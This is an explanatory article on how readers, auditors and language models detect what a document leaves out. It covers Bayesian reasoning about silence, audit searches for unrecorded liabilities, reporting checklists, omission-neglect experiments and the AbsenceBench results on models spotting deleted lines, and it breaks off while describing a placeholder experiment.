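# Training language models to notice what a document leaves out

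## What is a conspicuous absence, and when does silence tell a reader something?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now check contracts, research papers and safety reports for people who have no time to read them closely. Most checking starts from something on the page, such as a total that does not add up or a claim that its source does not support. A checker looking for missing content has no such starting point. Researchers began studying whether models can notice omissions fairly recently, but philosophers, historians and psychologists had already worked out much of the underlying logic while thinking about human readers.

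Each of these three invented documents has a conspicuous absence. A bank's offer of a five-year car loan sets out the interest rate, the monthly payment and the late fee, but not what happens if the borrower repays early. A machine-learning paper reports that a new training method brings a model to 71% on a reading test, which it calls "a substantial gain", but gives no score for the same model without the method. A plan for a warehouse full of lithium batteries has a two-page risk section that covers theft, flooding and staff shortages, but not fire.

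A reader could check every sentence in these documents, find no errors, and still not know what early repayment costs, whether the method helped, or whether anyone has thought about fire.

An omission is content that a document should contain, by some stated standard, but does not. Commission is the opposite error, in which content is added, altered or false, as when a bank's loan offer lists a fee of 1% and the contract sets 3%. The definition of omission needs a standard because every document leaves out nearly everything. The loan offer also leaves out the name of the bank's architect, but readers have no reason to expect it. An absence becomes conspicuous when the reader had grounds to expect the content, so a reviewer who reports an omission should explain those grounds.

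American securities law also distinguishes half-truths, which are true statements that leave out critical qualifying information, from pure omissions, where the speaker says nothing. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the company's subsidiary stored a fuel oil with about 3% sulphur, and a new international regulation was going to cap shipping fuel at 0.5%. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents, and its shares fell 41% when it later announced a drop in storage contracts. An investor sued for fraud. The Court held unanimously that the anti-fraud rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A commentary on JD Supra repeats the Court's illustration that a child who eats a whole cake makes a pure omission if he never mentions it, but tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert.

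What both children left out counts as an omission under the definition above, but a half-truth contains words that show the reviewer something is missing. The phrase "a substantial gain" makes no sense without a second number. The loan offer has no sentence about early repayment that would point to the missing fee, so the reviewer has to know from another source to expect one.

### Where the expectation comes from

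A source of expectation is the reader's reason for expecting something to be in the document. It can be an original text, a rule or checklist, a set of comparable documents, or reasoning about what the document is for, and each lets a reviewer prove something different.

An original text gives about the strongest possible proof that something was left out. If the reviewer has an earlier draft of the loan offer with a clause on early repayment, she can compare it with the final version and show exactly which words were removed. She can't show from this comparison that the final version needed them, because the bank may have dropped the early repayment fee.

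If a rule requires a document to state a fact, a reader can prove a breach without knowing the fact itself. In the US, Regulation Z (*§ 1026.18 Content of disclosures* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations) sets such a rule for many consumer loans other than ordinary mortgages. If interest accrues on the unpaid balance, the lender must state "whether or not" it may charge for early repayment. A lender that charges no fee must say so too, so a bank's offer that doesn't mention a fee breaks the rule either way.

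The very next paragraph of the regulation, on late payment, works differently: it asks only for a charge that may actually apply. The official commentary, in the CFPB's *§ 1026.18 Content of disclosures* (the CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau), makes this the general approach. Lenders need give these disclosures only "as applicable", and may drop irrelevant ones entirely. So if an offer has no line about late charges, the reviewer cannot prove a breach from the document alone. She would have to find out that the bank does charge for lateness. Checklists have a more obvious limit as well, which is that they contain only what their writers thought of. (Auditors have procedures for getting round some of this.)

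Suppose she has no rule but has forty loan offers from other banks, and thirty-six of them include a line on early repayment. She can now prove that this offer is unusual, but not that the bank owed anyone the line. If the whole industry omits a fee from its offers, the comparison won't reveal the omission. Comparable documents also let her count how often lenders without a fee say so, which determines what the silence means.

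Reasoning from a document's purpose can identify the widest range of omissions, but it usually provides the weakest evidence. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) discuss a maths teacher's reference for a university maths applicant that says only that he is punctual and polite. They explain why the letter harms him using philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the convention that speakers give as much information as the exchange requires. A letter meant to support a future mathematician should mention mathematics. By the same reasoning, the warehouse's risk section should mention fire, because the section exists to warn people about hazards and lithium batteries burn.

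The plan's author can reply that a separate fire plan exists, or that the insurer handles it, and the reviewer has no text to point to. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (2012), an essay on arguments from silence in Sherlock Holmes and biblical history, concludes that such arguments depend on the arguer's perceived authority and the audience's willingness to go along. That is about right for the plan's omission of fire, but it seems too pessimistic for the missing baseline, because the word "gain" already implies a comparison.

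### Bayes' rule for silence

Proving an omission and learning something from it are separate tasks. A reviewer who shows that the bank broke Regulation Z still does not know whether there is a fee. For that she needs Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, with silence as the evidence:

$$P(\text{fact}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{fact})\,P(\text{fact})}{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{fact})\,P(\text{fact})+P(\text{silence}\mid\text{no fact})\,P(\text{no fact})}$$

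The vertical bar means "given", and the "fact" is that the loan carries an early-repayment fee. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 20% of comparable loans have this fee, so the prior (the probability before reading the offer) is 0.2, and that a lender who charges it doesn't mention it 70% of the time. Whether silence should worry the borrower then depends on how often lenders without a fee also don't mention one.

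In a hypothetical set of 1,000 loan offers, 200 carry a fee, and 140 of those are silent about it. If lenders without a fee never mention the subject, all 800 of their offers are silent too, and the chance that a silent offer hides a fee is 140 out of 940, or about 0.15. This is below the prior of 0.20, so a silent offer is slightly reassuring, because some lenders with fees disclose them. If instead 80% of the lenders without a fee advertise that fact, only 160 of their offers are silent, and the chance of a fee is 140 out of 300, or about 0.47.

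| Lenders without a fee who stay silent | Chance of a fee, given silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.47 |
| 5% | 0.78 |

Lenders with something to disclose behave the same way in every row. A bank's silence is evidence that it has something to disclose only where lenders with nothing to disclose usually say so. In the 70% row, both groups are silent equally often, so the borrower learns nothing from silence.

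Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, express the rule as multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the two silence probabilities. Silence makes the fact more likely when the ratio is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. At exactly 1, the odds don't change. For the loan, the ratio is 0.7 in the top row and 3.5 in the third. Their example of a ratio of 1 is Bertrand Russell's teapot, supposedly orbiting the Sun and too small to detect from Earth. We would have no evidence of the teapot whether or not it existed, so the lack of evidence doesn't change the odds that it exists.

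This is also why the words "whether or not" in Regulation Z are useful. They push lenders without a fee to say so, which moves the market to a lower row of the table. In the late-charge paragraph, silence has the opposite meaning. If lenders reliably disclose late charges and leave the line out when they have none, a missing line is good evidence that there is no charge. With the same prior of 0.2, and only 5% of lenders that have a charge hiding it, silence lowers the probability of a charge to about 0.01. Harris and colleagues give the everyday example of a railway timetable, which lists every stop, so if Oxford is not on it, the train does not stop there. Philosophers call a list that readers can trust to be complete "epistemically closed", and closure comes in degrees. Someone who has searched the whole house for a red sock can be surer it is lost than someone who has looked only in the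 drawer and the washing machine.

Logic textbooks long classed inferences from missing evidence as a fallacy, the "argument from ignorance". Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that some versions are legitimate probabilistic reasoning and that the textbook examples are merely weak. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to an 1895 dispute about glaciers, in which one geologist credited the remark to another, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence. He wrote that if the sea had once covered the land, it would have left traces in innumerable places, and he called their absence "conspicuous". His argument was justified because he had a reason to expect the traces.

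### Would the author have known, and would the author have written it down?

The hard part in practice is estimating P(silence | fact). In *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018), Milstead borrows a method from the philosopher Timothy McGrew, who asks whether the writer of a historical source would have noticed the event if it happened, whether he would have recorded it if he noticed it, and whether the record would have survived for us to read. The product of these three probabilities approximates the chance that we would have a mention of the event.

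The product shrinks quickly. Suppose the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the author would not have recorded something that never occurred. If the probability for each of the three questions is 0.9, an event that happened has about a 0.73 chance of being mentioned, and silence raises the probability that nothing happened from 0.5 to 0.79. If the probability for each is 0.67, silence raises it to less than 0.6.

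For a modern document, the survival question becomes whether the reviewer has everything. The fire assessment may be in an appendix that nobody attached. In Milstead's main case, the Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that the early bishop Papias did not know certain gospels, because the later historian Eusebius does not report him mentioning them. Cassels therefore inferred Papias's silence from Eusebius's, in an argument with six steps. If each step has a 0.95 probability of holding, the argument raises the probability of its conclusion from 0.5 to 0.79. If each has a probability of 0.6, the conclusion stays barely above 0.5. A reviewer who has only a summary of a safety report is in the same position, since the hazard may be missing from the report itself or only from the summary.

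Harris and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. They gave 95 Cardiff undergraduates a fictional application from "James", who wanted to study mathematics, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place. The ratings fell when his maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. The same words from a tutor who met James once a term had no reliable effect, presumably because the tutor would not have known about his maths. When the teacher first praised his mathematical ability, the remark about punctuality raised the ratings.

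The students also estimated how likely the referee was to keep quiet about James's ability if he had it and if he lacked it. Predictions that Harris and colleagues worked out from those estimates correlated with the students' ratings at 0.43. They call this strong, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between people, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the inference than for its size. Young and colleagues found a similar effect of knowledge with 325 British adults: a politician's refusal to answer a question about tax reform moved opinion further when the politician was the finance minister than when he was a junior member of parliament. (Motive mattered too, and an author who gains by staying silent complicates the sum.)

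One objection is that the numbers are guesses. The philosopher John Lange argued in 1966 that many historical events have no parallel, so there is no frequency to look up. Milstead responds by trying the most and least generous values and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Reviewers of loan offers can estimate frequencies more easily than historians because they can collect other offers and count, but reviewers of a one-off safety plan have little advantage over historians.

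Brewer proposes worrying less about the number. Geologists studying the early Earth treat missing rocks as evidence even when the rocks might well have eroded, and Brewer defends this practice because it prompts useful investigation into why the rocks are missing. An absence can therefore be a good reason to look further without being enough to support a conclusion. This approach suits the borrower, who can ask the bank, but it suits a reviewer less well if she raises forty queries per document and thirty-eight of them lead to nothing.

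### Measuring a reviewer, and training one

In research on language models, the reviewer is often an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to assess another text and return a verdict or score. To test the judge, researchers can give it a mix of complete and incomplete documents. The detection rate is the share of incomplete documents it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of complete documents it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a judge that flags every document detects every omission.

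When omissions are rare, a judge with fairly good detection and false-alarm rates can still be wrong most of the time when it flags one. Suppose a judge has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and one document in ten has an omission. Out of 1,000 documents, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 180, so fewer than a third of its flags point to a real gap. This calculation is another application of Bayes' rule, with the flag as the evidence.

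Other tests ask the reviewer to name the missing items. Precision is the share of the reported items that are right, and recall is the share of the true items that the reviewer reported. Say a document lacks ten things, and the reviewer lists eight, of which six are correct. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/10, or 0.6. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.75\times 0.6}{0.75+0.6}\approx 0.67$$

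F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a reviewer can't score well by guessing. A reviewer that lists a hundred possible gaps, including all ten real ones, has perfect recall but a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18.

All of these scores need an answer key, and for omissions the key depends on where the expectation comes from. If the tester deleted ten passages from a report, the key is those ten passages. A reviewer that correctly points out an eleventh gap, already present in the original report, loses precision because the key doesn't include it.

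Training methods run into the same difficulty, because somebody usually has to know what is missing from a document before a model can learn to find it. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on a smaller set of examples, here perhaps incomplete documents paired with lists of what they lack. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. With either method, the easiest way to know what is missing is to remove it oneself.

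## How do auditors and other professional reviewers search for what is missing?

Financial auditors examine a company's accounts without knowing whether a debt is missing, and sometimes the people who prepared the accounts hope the auditors won't find it. Leaving out a debt makes a company look healthier than it is, so auditors have had a strong reason to work out how to search for omissions.

When managers present accounts, they make claims about them, openly or by implication, which auditors call assertions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sorts assertions into five categories in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence. "Existence or occurrence" is the claim that the assets, debts and transactions in the accounts are real, which is false if a sale was invented. "Completeness" is the claim that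 the accounts include everything they should, so a single unrecorded bill makes it false. The other three categories cover amounts, rights and obligations, and presentation and disclosure.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)*, a standard on assessing where accounts are likely to be wrong, has its own list of assertions. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, reproduces the list. Completeness there means that the company has recorded every transaction it should have recorded and that its statements include every related disclosure they should include. A disclosure is usually a note to the figures, such as a warning about a lawsuit. The American standard puts disclosures in a separate category. Both definitions depend on the word "should", as the definition of an omission does, and accounting rules determine much of what should be included.

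### Which direction to test in

A hypothetical furniture maker's financial year ends on 31 December. Its list of unpaid suppliers has 38 entries totalling $412,000. An auditor can pick an entry, such as $18,000 for timber, and look for the invoice and delivery note behind it. Auditors call this vouching, and it can reveal a false entry, such as one for timber that never arrived.

She could vouch all 38 entries, though, and still miss an unpaid bill for steel, because the bill has no entry to start from. To find it, she has to do what auditors call tracing, which means starting with a delivery note or a bank payment and following it forward to see whether the debt is on the list.

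AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, uses debts to suppliers to explain the difference between testing for overstatement and testing for understatement. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts can usefully test the recorded ones. If the auditor suspects understatement, AUASB says the same test is not relevant. The auditor instead needs to examine later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements, or delivery records that nobody has matched to an invoice. PCAOB also says the relevance of evidence depends on whether the auditor designed the test to find overstatement or understatement.

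Auditors sometimes test every item in an account instead of a sample, and software has made this easier, but testing more recorded items doesn't help them find items that were never recorded. Similarly, a reader who checks each sentence of a report against its sources is vouching, and however careful she is, she checks only what the report includes.

### The search for unrecorded liabilities

Unrecorded liabilities, which are debts missing from a company's books, tend to surface on their own because suppliers send bills and seek payment. Auditors usually finish their work weeks or months after the year end, so they can check December's records against January's paperwork. McGraw Hill's *key terms* defines the subsequent period as the time from the balance sheet date to the date of the auditors' report.

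The auditor of the furniture company first adds up the supplier list and checks that the total agrees with the general ledger, the company's main record of its accounts. A McGraw Hill auditing textbook puts this step first. The check can confirm that the list and the ledger match, but it can't reveal a bill that nobody entered, because that bill is missing from both.

The same McGraw Hill textbook then sets out the search itself. She asks managers how they catch late bills when they close the books. She goes through the large purchases and payments recorded in the first weeks of the new year and uses the invoice or delivery record to work out whether the company already owed the money on 31 December. She looks through the files of orders, delivery records and invoices that have no matching partner. She may also write to suppliers, including some whose recorded balance is small or zero. At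 the furniture company, this produces six items:

| What the auditor finds | Amount | When the debt arose | On the year-end list? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment on 9 January for timber | $18,000 | Delivered 22 December | Yes | Correct |
| Payment on 14 January for steel | $26,000 | Delivered 19 December | No | Missing |
| Payment on 20 January for packaging | $11,000 | Delivered 6 January | No | Rightly absent |
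| Payment on 27 January for legal advice, invoiced 15 January | $9,000 | Work done in November | No | Missing |
| Delivery record for glass, with no invoice yet | $14,000 | Delivered 30 December | No | Missing |
| Statement from a varnish supplier listed at zero | $21,000 | Delivered in December | No | Missing |

The four missing debts come to $70,000. The company owed its suppliers at least $482,000, and its list was nearly 15% too low.

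The packaging is rightly absent from the list, because the company didn't owe anything for it until January. An auditor who flagged every January payment without a December entry would wrongly flag it. The legal bill looks like a January cost from its invoice date, and only the description of the work shows that the debt belongs to the old year. She couldn't have found the glass by checking payments, because the company hadn't paid for it yet.

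An auditor who looks only at payments above $5,000 can miss a dozen small bills, and a debt that nobody bills or pays before she signs her report may leave no paperwork. According to McGraw Hill's glossary, interest, rent, salaries and pensions build up over time, generally without invoices or statements. For those debts, she needs another way of knowing what to expect.

### Expectations, outside witnesses and signed statements

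Auditors use analytical procedures for costs that follow a pattern. The PCAOB defines these as evaluating financial information through "plausible relationships" among financial and non-financial data, and investigating significant differences from what the auditor expected. Say the furniture company rents its workshop for $8,000 a month. The auditor expects $96,000 for the year and decides to investigate any difference above $4,000. The accounts show $88,000. The gap equals one month's rent, so she checks whether anyone recorded December's rent.

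It helps the auditor to work out the expected rent of $96,000 before opening the ledger, since $88,000 looks reasonable to someone with no figure in mind. The gap only shows her where to look, because the landlord may have given the company a free month. The method also fails for amounts below the threshold and for one-off debts such as a legal settlement, which don't follow a pattern she could use to predict them. If she bases her expectation on last year's accounts and the company left out the same cost last year, the two figures will match despite the omission.

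A confirmation is a written reply that an outside party, such as a bank, customer or supplier, sends directly to the auditor. The PCAOB generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable, independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Textbooks appear to disagree about whether confirmations help find missing debts. A McGraw Hill textbook lists them among the tests for completeness, but *Audit Of Financial Statement Components*, a Malaysian polytechnic textbook, accepts them as evidence that recorded debts exist but not that the list is complete.

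The disagreement mostly disappears when we consider which suppliers receive the letters. An auditor who writes to the suppliers with the largest balances will mainly confirm debts she already knows about. *Audit Of Financial Statement Components* itself recommends choosing accounts by transaction volume, because the risk is that debts are understated. The varnish supplier, which traded heavily all year but has a balance of zero, ranks last by balance but near the top by transaction volume. No ranking includes a supplier that doesn't appear in the books.

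Auditors can also ask outsiders to confirm that something does not exist. AUASB's example is a "side agreement", a separate deal that changes the terms of a sale. If a shop has a private promise that it can return all its unsold chairs, the furniture company may have counted the sale too early. The contract on file won't mention the promise, but the shop knows about it. (So a shop that helped to hide the deal can also lie about it.)

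Auditors constantly question managers, who know more about the company than anyone outside it, but neither standard-setter lets auditors rely only on the answers. AUASB says that enquiry alone ordinarily does not provide enough evidence "of the absence of a material misstatement" (an error large enough to matter to readers). It adds that auditors may need managers to confirm spoken answers in writing, in documents called written representations. For example, a manager might sign a statement that the company has told the auditor about every lawsuit against it.

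Such a statement makes it harder for managers to stay silent, because a manager who signs it without disclosing a known lawsuit has said something false, and people are easier to hold responsible for a false statement than for an omission. It won't uncover a lawsuit that the manager has forgotten. AUASB also counts a refusal to sign as audit evidence. This is sound by the reasoning in the previous section, since managers with nothing to hide normally sign.

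Auditors often check the notes to the accounts against a disclosure checklist, a long list of items drawn from the accounting rules. The checklist helps them catch a standard note that somebody forgot, but it works much less well when the duty to disclose depends on a fact outside the document, as with the bank's late charges. An auditor who doesn't know about a lawsuit will mark the lawsuit item "not applicable". An auditor may also tick off an item because the notes include a vague paragraph copied from last year, even though that paragraph is inadequate.

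Auditors do not always carry out these procedures well. In a quarterly update on its reviews of auditors' work, ACCA describes completeness as a common issue that it has raised before and that "remains significant".

### Giving the checklist to the author

Medical journals have tried to prevent omissions by giving the checklist to the people who write the reports. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) first appeared in 1996 and lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain. The 2025 version has 30 items. One is a description of how the researchers hid the next treatment assignment from the staff enrolling patients, a precaution called allocation concealment. Without it, a doctor who knows that the next patient will get the placebo can hold back someone who is very ill.

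A Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues (2012) used 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials to compare the completeness of trial reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT and journals that didn't. Reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest was for allocation concealment, which 45% of reports in endorsing journals described adequately, compared with 22% elsewhere.

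That is a real difference, but more than half of the reports in endorsing journals still lacked an adequate account of a basic safeguard. Endorsement often meant little more than a line in the instructions to authors. We also can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference CONSORT caused, because journals that endorse reporting standards may attract more careful researchers anyway.

A small experiment gives better evidence of cause. Barnes and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial report*, asked 41 students to draft the methods section of a trial report. For a randomly chosen half of the topics, each student used a tool that displayed the relevant CONSORT items, with explanations, next to the writing space. Completeness averaged 7.1 out of 10 with the tool and 5.0 without it. Showing authors each item as they write seems to help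 much more than a journal's general endorsement, though researchers under pressure to publish may respond differently from students doing an exercise.

A trial report may omit a safeguard that the trial used. Soares and colleagues (2004), in *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*, compared the published papers of an American cancer research group with the trials' original protocols. Every trial had used allocation concealment, but only about two-fifths of the papers reported it, so in this group a paper's failure to mention concealment was no evidence that the trial lacked it.

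### How well people notice gaps without help

Psychologists have tested whether experienced people notice when something is missing, and the results are fairly discouraging. This may be why auditors and journal editors need such elaborate procedures.

The best-known experiments are in *Fault Trees*, by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted in 2012). A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use them to estimate the risks of complicated systems such as nuclear reactors, and the estimate omits any cause that nobody thought of.

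The researchers used a more familiar failure, a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a last category for "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and the figures. Participants estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each category would account for. One group of 93 people saw the full tree. A second group, of 29, saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third, of 26, without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions warned all three groups that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

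People who saw the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. People who saw the tree without those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "other", but they attributed only 14.0%. Professional mechanics, averaging about 15 years of experience, took the same test, 13 with the full tree and 16 with a cut-down one.

| Who judged, and which branches were missing | Share given to "other" | Share that "other" should have had | Part of the missing share that reached "other" |
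|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The last column divides the growth in "other" by the share that the deleted branches had in the full tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as "almost as insensitive as lay persons", which seems a little harsh, because on the same tree mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share into "other", while students moved about a sixth. The size of that advantage is uncertain because there were so few mechanics. Even so, professional mechanics looking at a diagram with no ignition system gave the missing causes less than half the weight they should have had.

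Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and category redefinition in the fault tree paradigm*, offered a more charitable explanation. Someone who finds no ignition branch may reasonably file a loose wire under "battery", which would raise the battery's share even if the person had forgotten nothing. This probably accounts for part of the result. It fits less well with a second study that Slovic and colleagues report, in which people who saw a cut-down tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. Moving a cause to another category shouldn't change that overall estimate.

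That second result matters for readers of safety documents, because a risk section that leaves out a hazard can make the whole project look safer as well as failing to warn about the hazard. Slovic and colleagues mention the Teton Dam in Idaho, which collapsed in 1976 after engineers had been certain they had solved its construction problems. At the time, engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for a new dam, although about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir first filled. A reviewer could have learned to expect that risk from the record of other dams, but not from the plans for any single dam.

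People have trouble noticing what is missing in much simpler tasks too. Around 1970 the psychologists Herbert Jenkins and Robert Sainsbury trained pigeons to tell apart two displays that differed in a single feature, such as a dot. The pigeons learned to peck only at the display with the dot when that one meant food, but when the display *without* the dot meant food, they mostly went on pecking at both. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect. Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980), in *The feature-positive effect in adult human subjects*, found the same effect in students. The students had to work out what distinguished correct displays of symbols from incorrect ones, and they found the rule far more easily when an extra symbol marked the correct display than when its absence did.

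The students had both displays to compare, so the missing symbol was visible on half of them. Someone who reads a single loan offer has less to compare it with. Shoppers tend to form a firm opinion of a product from the few attributes in its description, as though the missing ones didn't matter. Consumer researchers call this omission neglect. For example, shoppers confidently rate a camera whose description lists three good features but omits the lens.

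Several remedies have helped. Fault-tree participants who were told to think about completeness gave "other" a larger share, but it was still too small. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (1997), in *Contextual influences on judgment based on limited information*, found that people judged a sparsely described product more moderately when they saw it alongside products with fuller descriptions. Kardes and colleagues (2006), in *Debiasing omission neglect*, got a similar improvement by asking consumers to think about their criteria before they read about the product.

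An auditor can work out the year's rent before she opens the ledger, much as a reader can list what a description should mention before reading it. A reader who has already written "lens" on her list has a reason to notice that the description doesn't mention one, because she thought of it independently.

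## Can a model spot a deletion when it has the original text?

A reviewer who has the original text can check whether each of its lines is still in the copy, so she doesn't need to think of "lens" herself. This is the simplest form of the problem, which makes it a good first test of a language model.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) tested whether 14 models could spot deletions. Each model was given an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed at random, and had to list exactly the missing lines. The prompts presented this as an everyday task, such as helping a student find out which lines of a poem he forgot to recite.

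The documents were poems, number sequences and pull requests. The poems came from Project Gutenberg and ran from 100 to 1,000 lines. The number sequences were artificial, with a fixed step between neighbouring numbers, in rising, falling or random order. The pull requests, which show the lines of code a programmer wants to add to or remove from a software project, came from 20 busy projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers deleted only changed lines that appeared once.

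Fu and colleagues give a total of 4,302 items. The project's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *AbsenceBench* (2025) reproduces, gives the same total, but its counts of 1,191 poems, 1,200 sequences and 887 pull requests add up to 3,278. An original and its copy together average about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read), so the documents are short by current standards.

The score is F1, multiplied by 100 and pooled over all documents of one kind. A model that copied every original in full would score about 18.

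| Model | Average | Pull requests | Number sequences | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.2 | 30.9 | 95.4 | 87.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 69.6 | 40.0 | 96.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 91.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 26.2 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| o3-mini, reasoning | 60.7 | 38.9 | 78.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 39.4 | 48.1 | 38.4 |
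| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 30.4 | 23.1 | 29.5 | 38.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 4.9 |

These are poor results for a simple task that only requires comparing two texts line by line. Mixtral scored 4.9 on poems, far below what it would have scored by copying out the whole poem. Oddly, the ranking of the models almost disappears on pull requests. GPT-4o is nearly 28 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on average, but less than a point behind on pull requests.

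### Are added lines easier to find?

Models had already done very well on the needle-in-a-haystack test, which asks a model to find an out-of-place sentence hidden in a long text. Fu and colleagues wanted to know whether deletions were inherently harder to spot or whether their test was harder for some other reason, such as having many changes per document. To find out, they took the poems and pull requests, added lines about Harry Potter at the same rate as they had deleted lines, and asked three models to list the additions.

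| Model | Pull requests, deleted lines | Pull requests, added lines | Poems, deleted lines | Poems, added lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.7 | 97.1 | 73.5 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 31.3 | 92.1 | 30.2 | 99.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0 | 86.2 | 32.8 | 99.5 |

The average gap across the six pairs is 56.9 percentage points. Fu and colleagues report this figure twice, once as the drop from the "original" needle test and once as the drop from their own insertion test. The match is exact, so both passages refer to the insertion test. The average excludes the number sequences, on which the models did best.

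The gap is real, but it probably exaggerates how much harder deletions are to spot than additions. A reader can spot a line about Hogwarts in a Victorian poem without looking at the original, and the prompt also told the models that the extra lines concerned Harry Potter characters. To find a deleted line, the model has to compare the two texts.

A fairer control would swap the two documents. If the shortened poem comes first and the full poem second, the deleted lines become additions in the poet's own style. Both versions would then require the same comparison, and any remaining gap would be better evidence that the difficulty comes from absence itself.

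### More reasoning and fewer deletions

Some models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Fu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without this reasoning. Reasoning raised their average score by about 5 points, a relative gain of 7.9%. Gemini improved by 7.6 points and Claude by 2.7, though Claude did slightly worse on poems.

Reasoning added about 8,000 tokens per item on average, nearly three times the length of the original document. Gemini wrote 5.7 times the document's length. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were rebuilding the original in their reasoning to compare it with the copy. That is sensible for a short poem, but it would take a lot of tokens for a long contract. The ability to reason also didn't guarantee a good score, since DeepSeek-R1 did worse than GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode.

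In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of deleted lines from none to half. Three models did worse when fewer lines were missing, most clearly on poems and sequences. The researchers suggest that when many lines are deleted, the gaps are often next to each other, so a model can recite a run of missing lines until it reaches one that is still there, while scattered single deletions interrupt it more often.

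Part of the effect may come from the F1 score. Suppose a model finds 80% of the missing lines in a 100-line poem and wrongly lists 5% of the lines that are still there. With 50 lines missing, it lists 40 correctly and two or three wrongly, for an F1 of about 0.86. With five missing, it lists four correctly and nearly five wrongly, and its F1 falls to 0.58, although it is no worse at judging any single line. Reviewers who look for rare omissions face the same base-rate problem. It matters in practice because someone who quietly cuts text from a contract usually cuts only one clause.

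Length also mattered, mainly for poems, where it accounted for about 55% of the variation in scores, compared with 19% for sequences and 8% for pull requests.

### The attention hypothesis

Fu and colleagues propose that deletions are hard to spot because of how these models process text. All 14 are transformers, neural networks built around an operation called attention, which lets the network use other parts of the text as it processes each token.

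For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label to search, and the value like the content behind the label. The network compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ that it can see, and turns the results into weights:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

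Here $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ is a key, and $d$ is the length of each list. A key that closely matches the query gets a large weight. The network then multiplies each value by its weight and passes on the sum.

Suppose an original reads 117, 121, 125, 129 and a copy reads 117, 125, 129. If somebody had added the word "Hermione" to the copy, that word would have a key, and a query for out-of-place text could match it. The missing 121 has no position in the copy, so it has no key there. A query for 121 has no good match, but the attention formula has no built-in result for "nothing found". The attention weights must still add up to 1, so they fall on whatever else is in the text.

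This makes it plausible that deletions are harder to detect, but not that they are undetectable. The original is also in the model's context, and 121 has a key there. When the model processes 125 straight after 117 in the copy, it can attend to 117 in the original and find that 121 followed it. The deletion leaves 125 in an unexpected position, and 125 has a key that the model can attend to.

### What the placeholder experiment can show

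Fu and colleagues tested the hypothesis by putting a marker in the copy wherever they had deleted a line. The marker was either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or ten underscores. If models miss deletions because a gap has no key to attend to, a marker should help by providing one.

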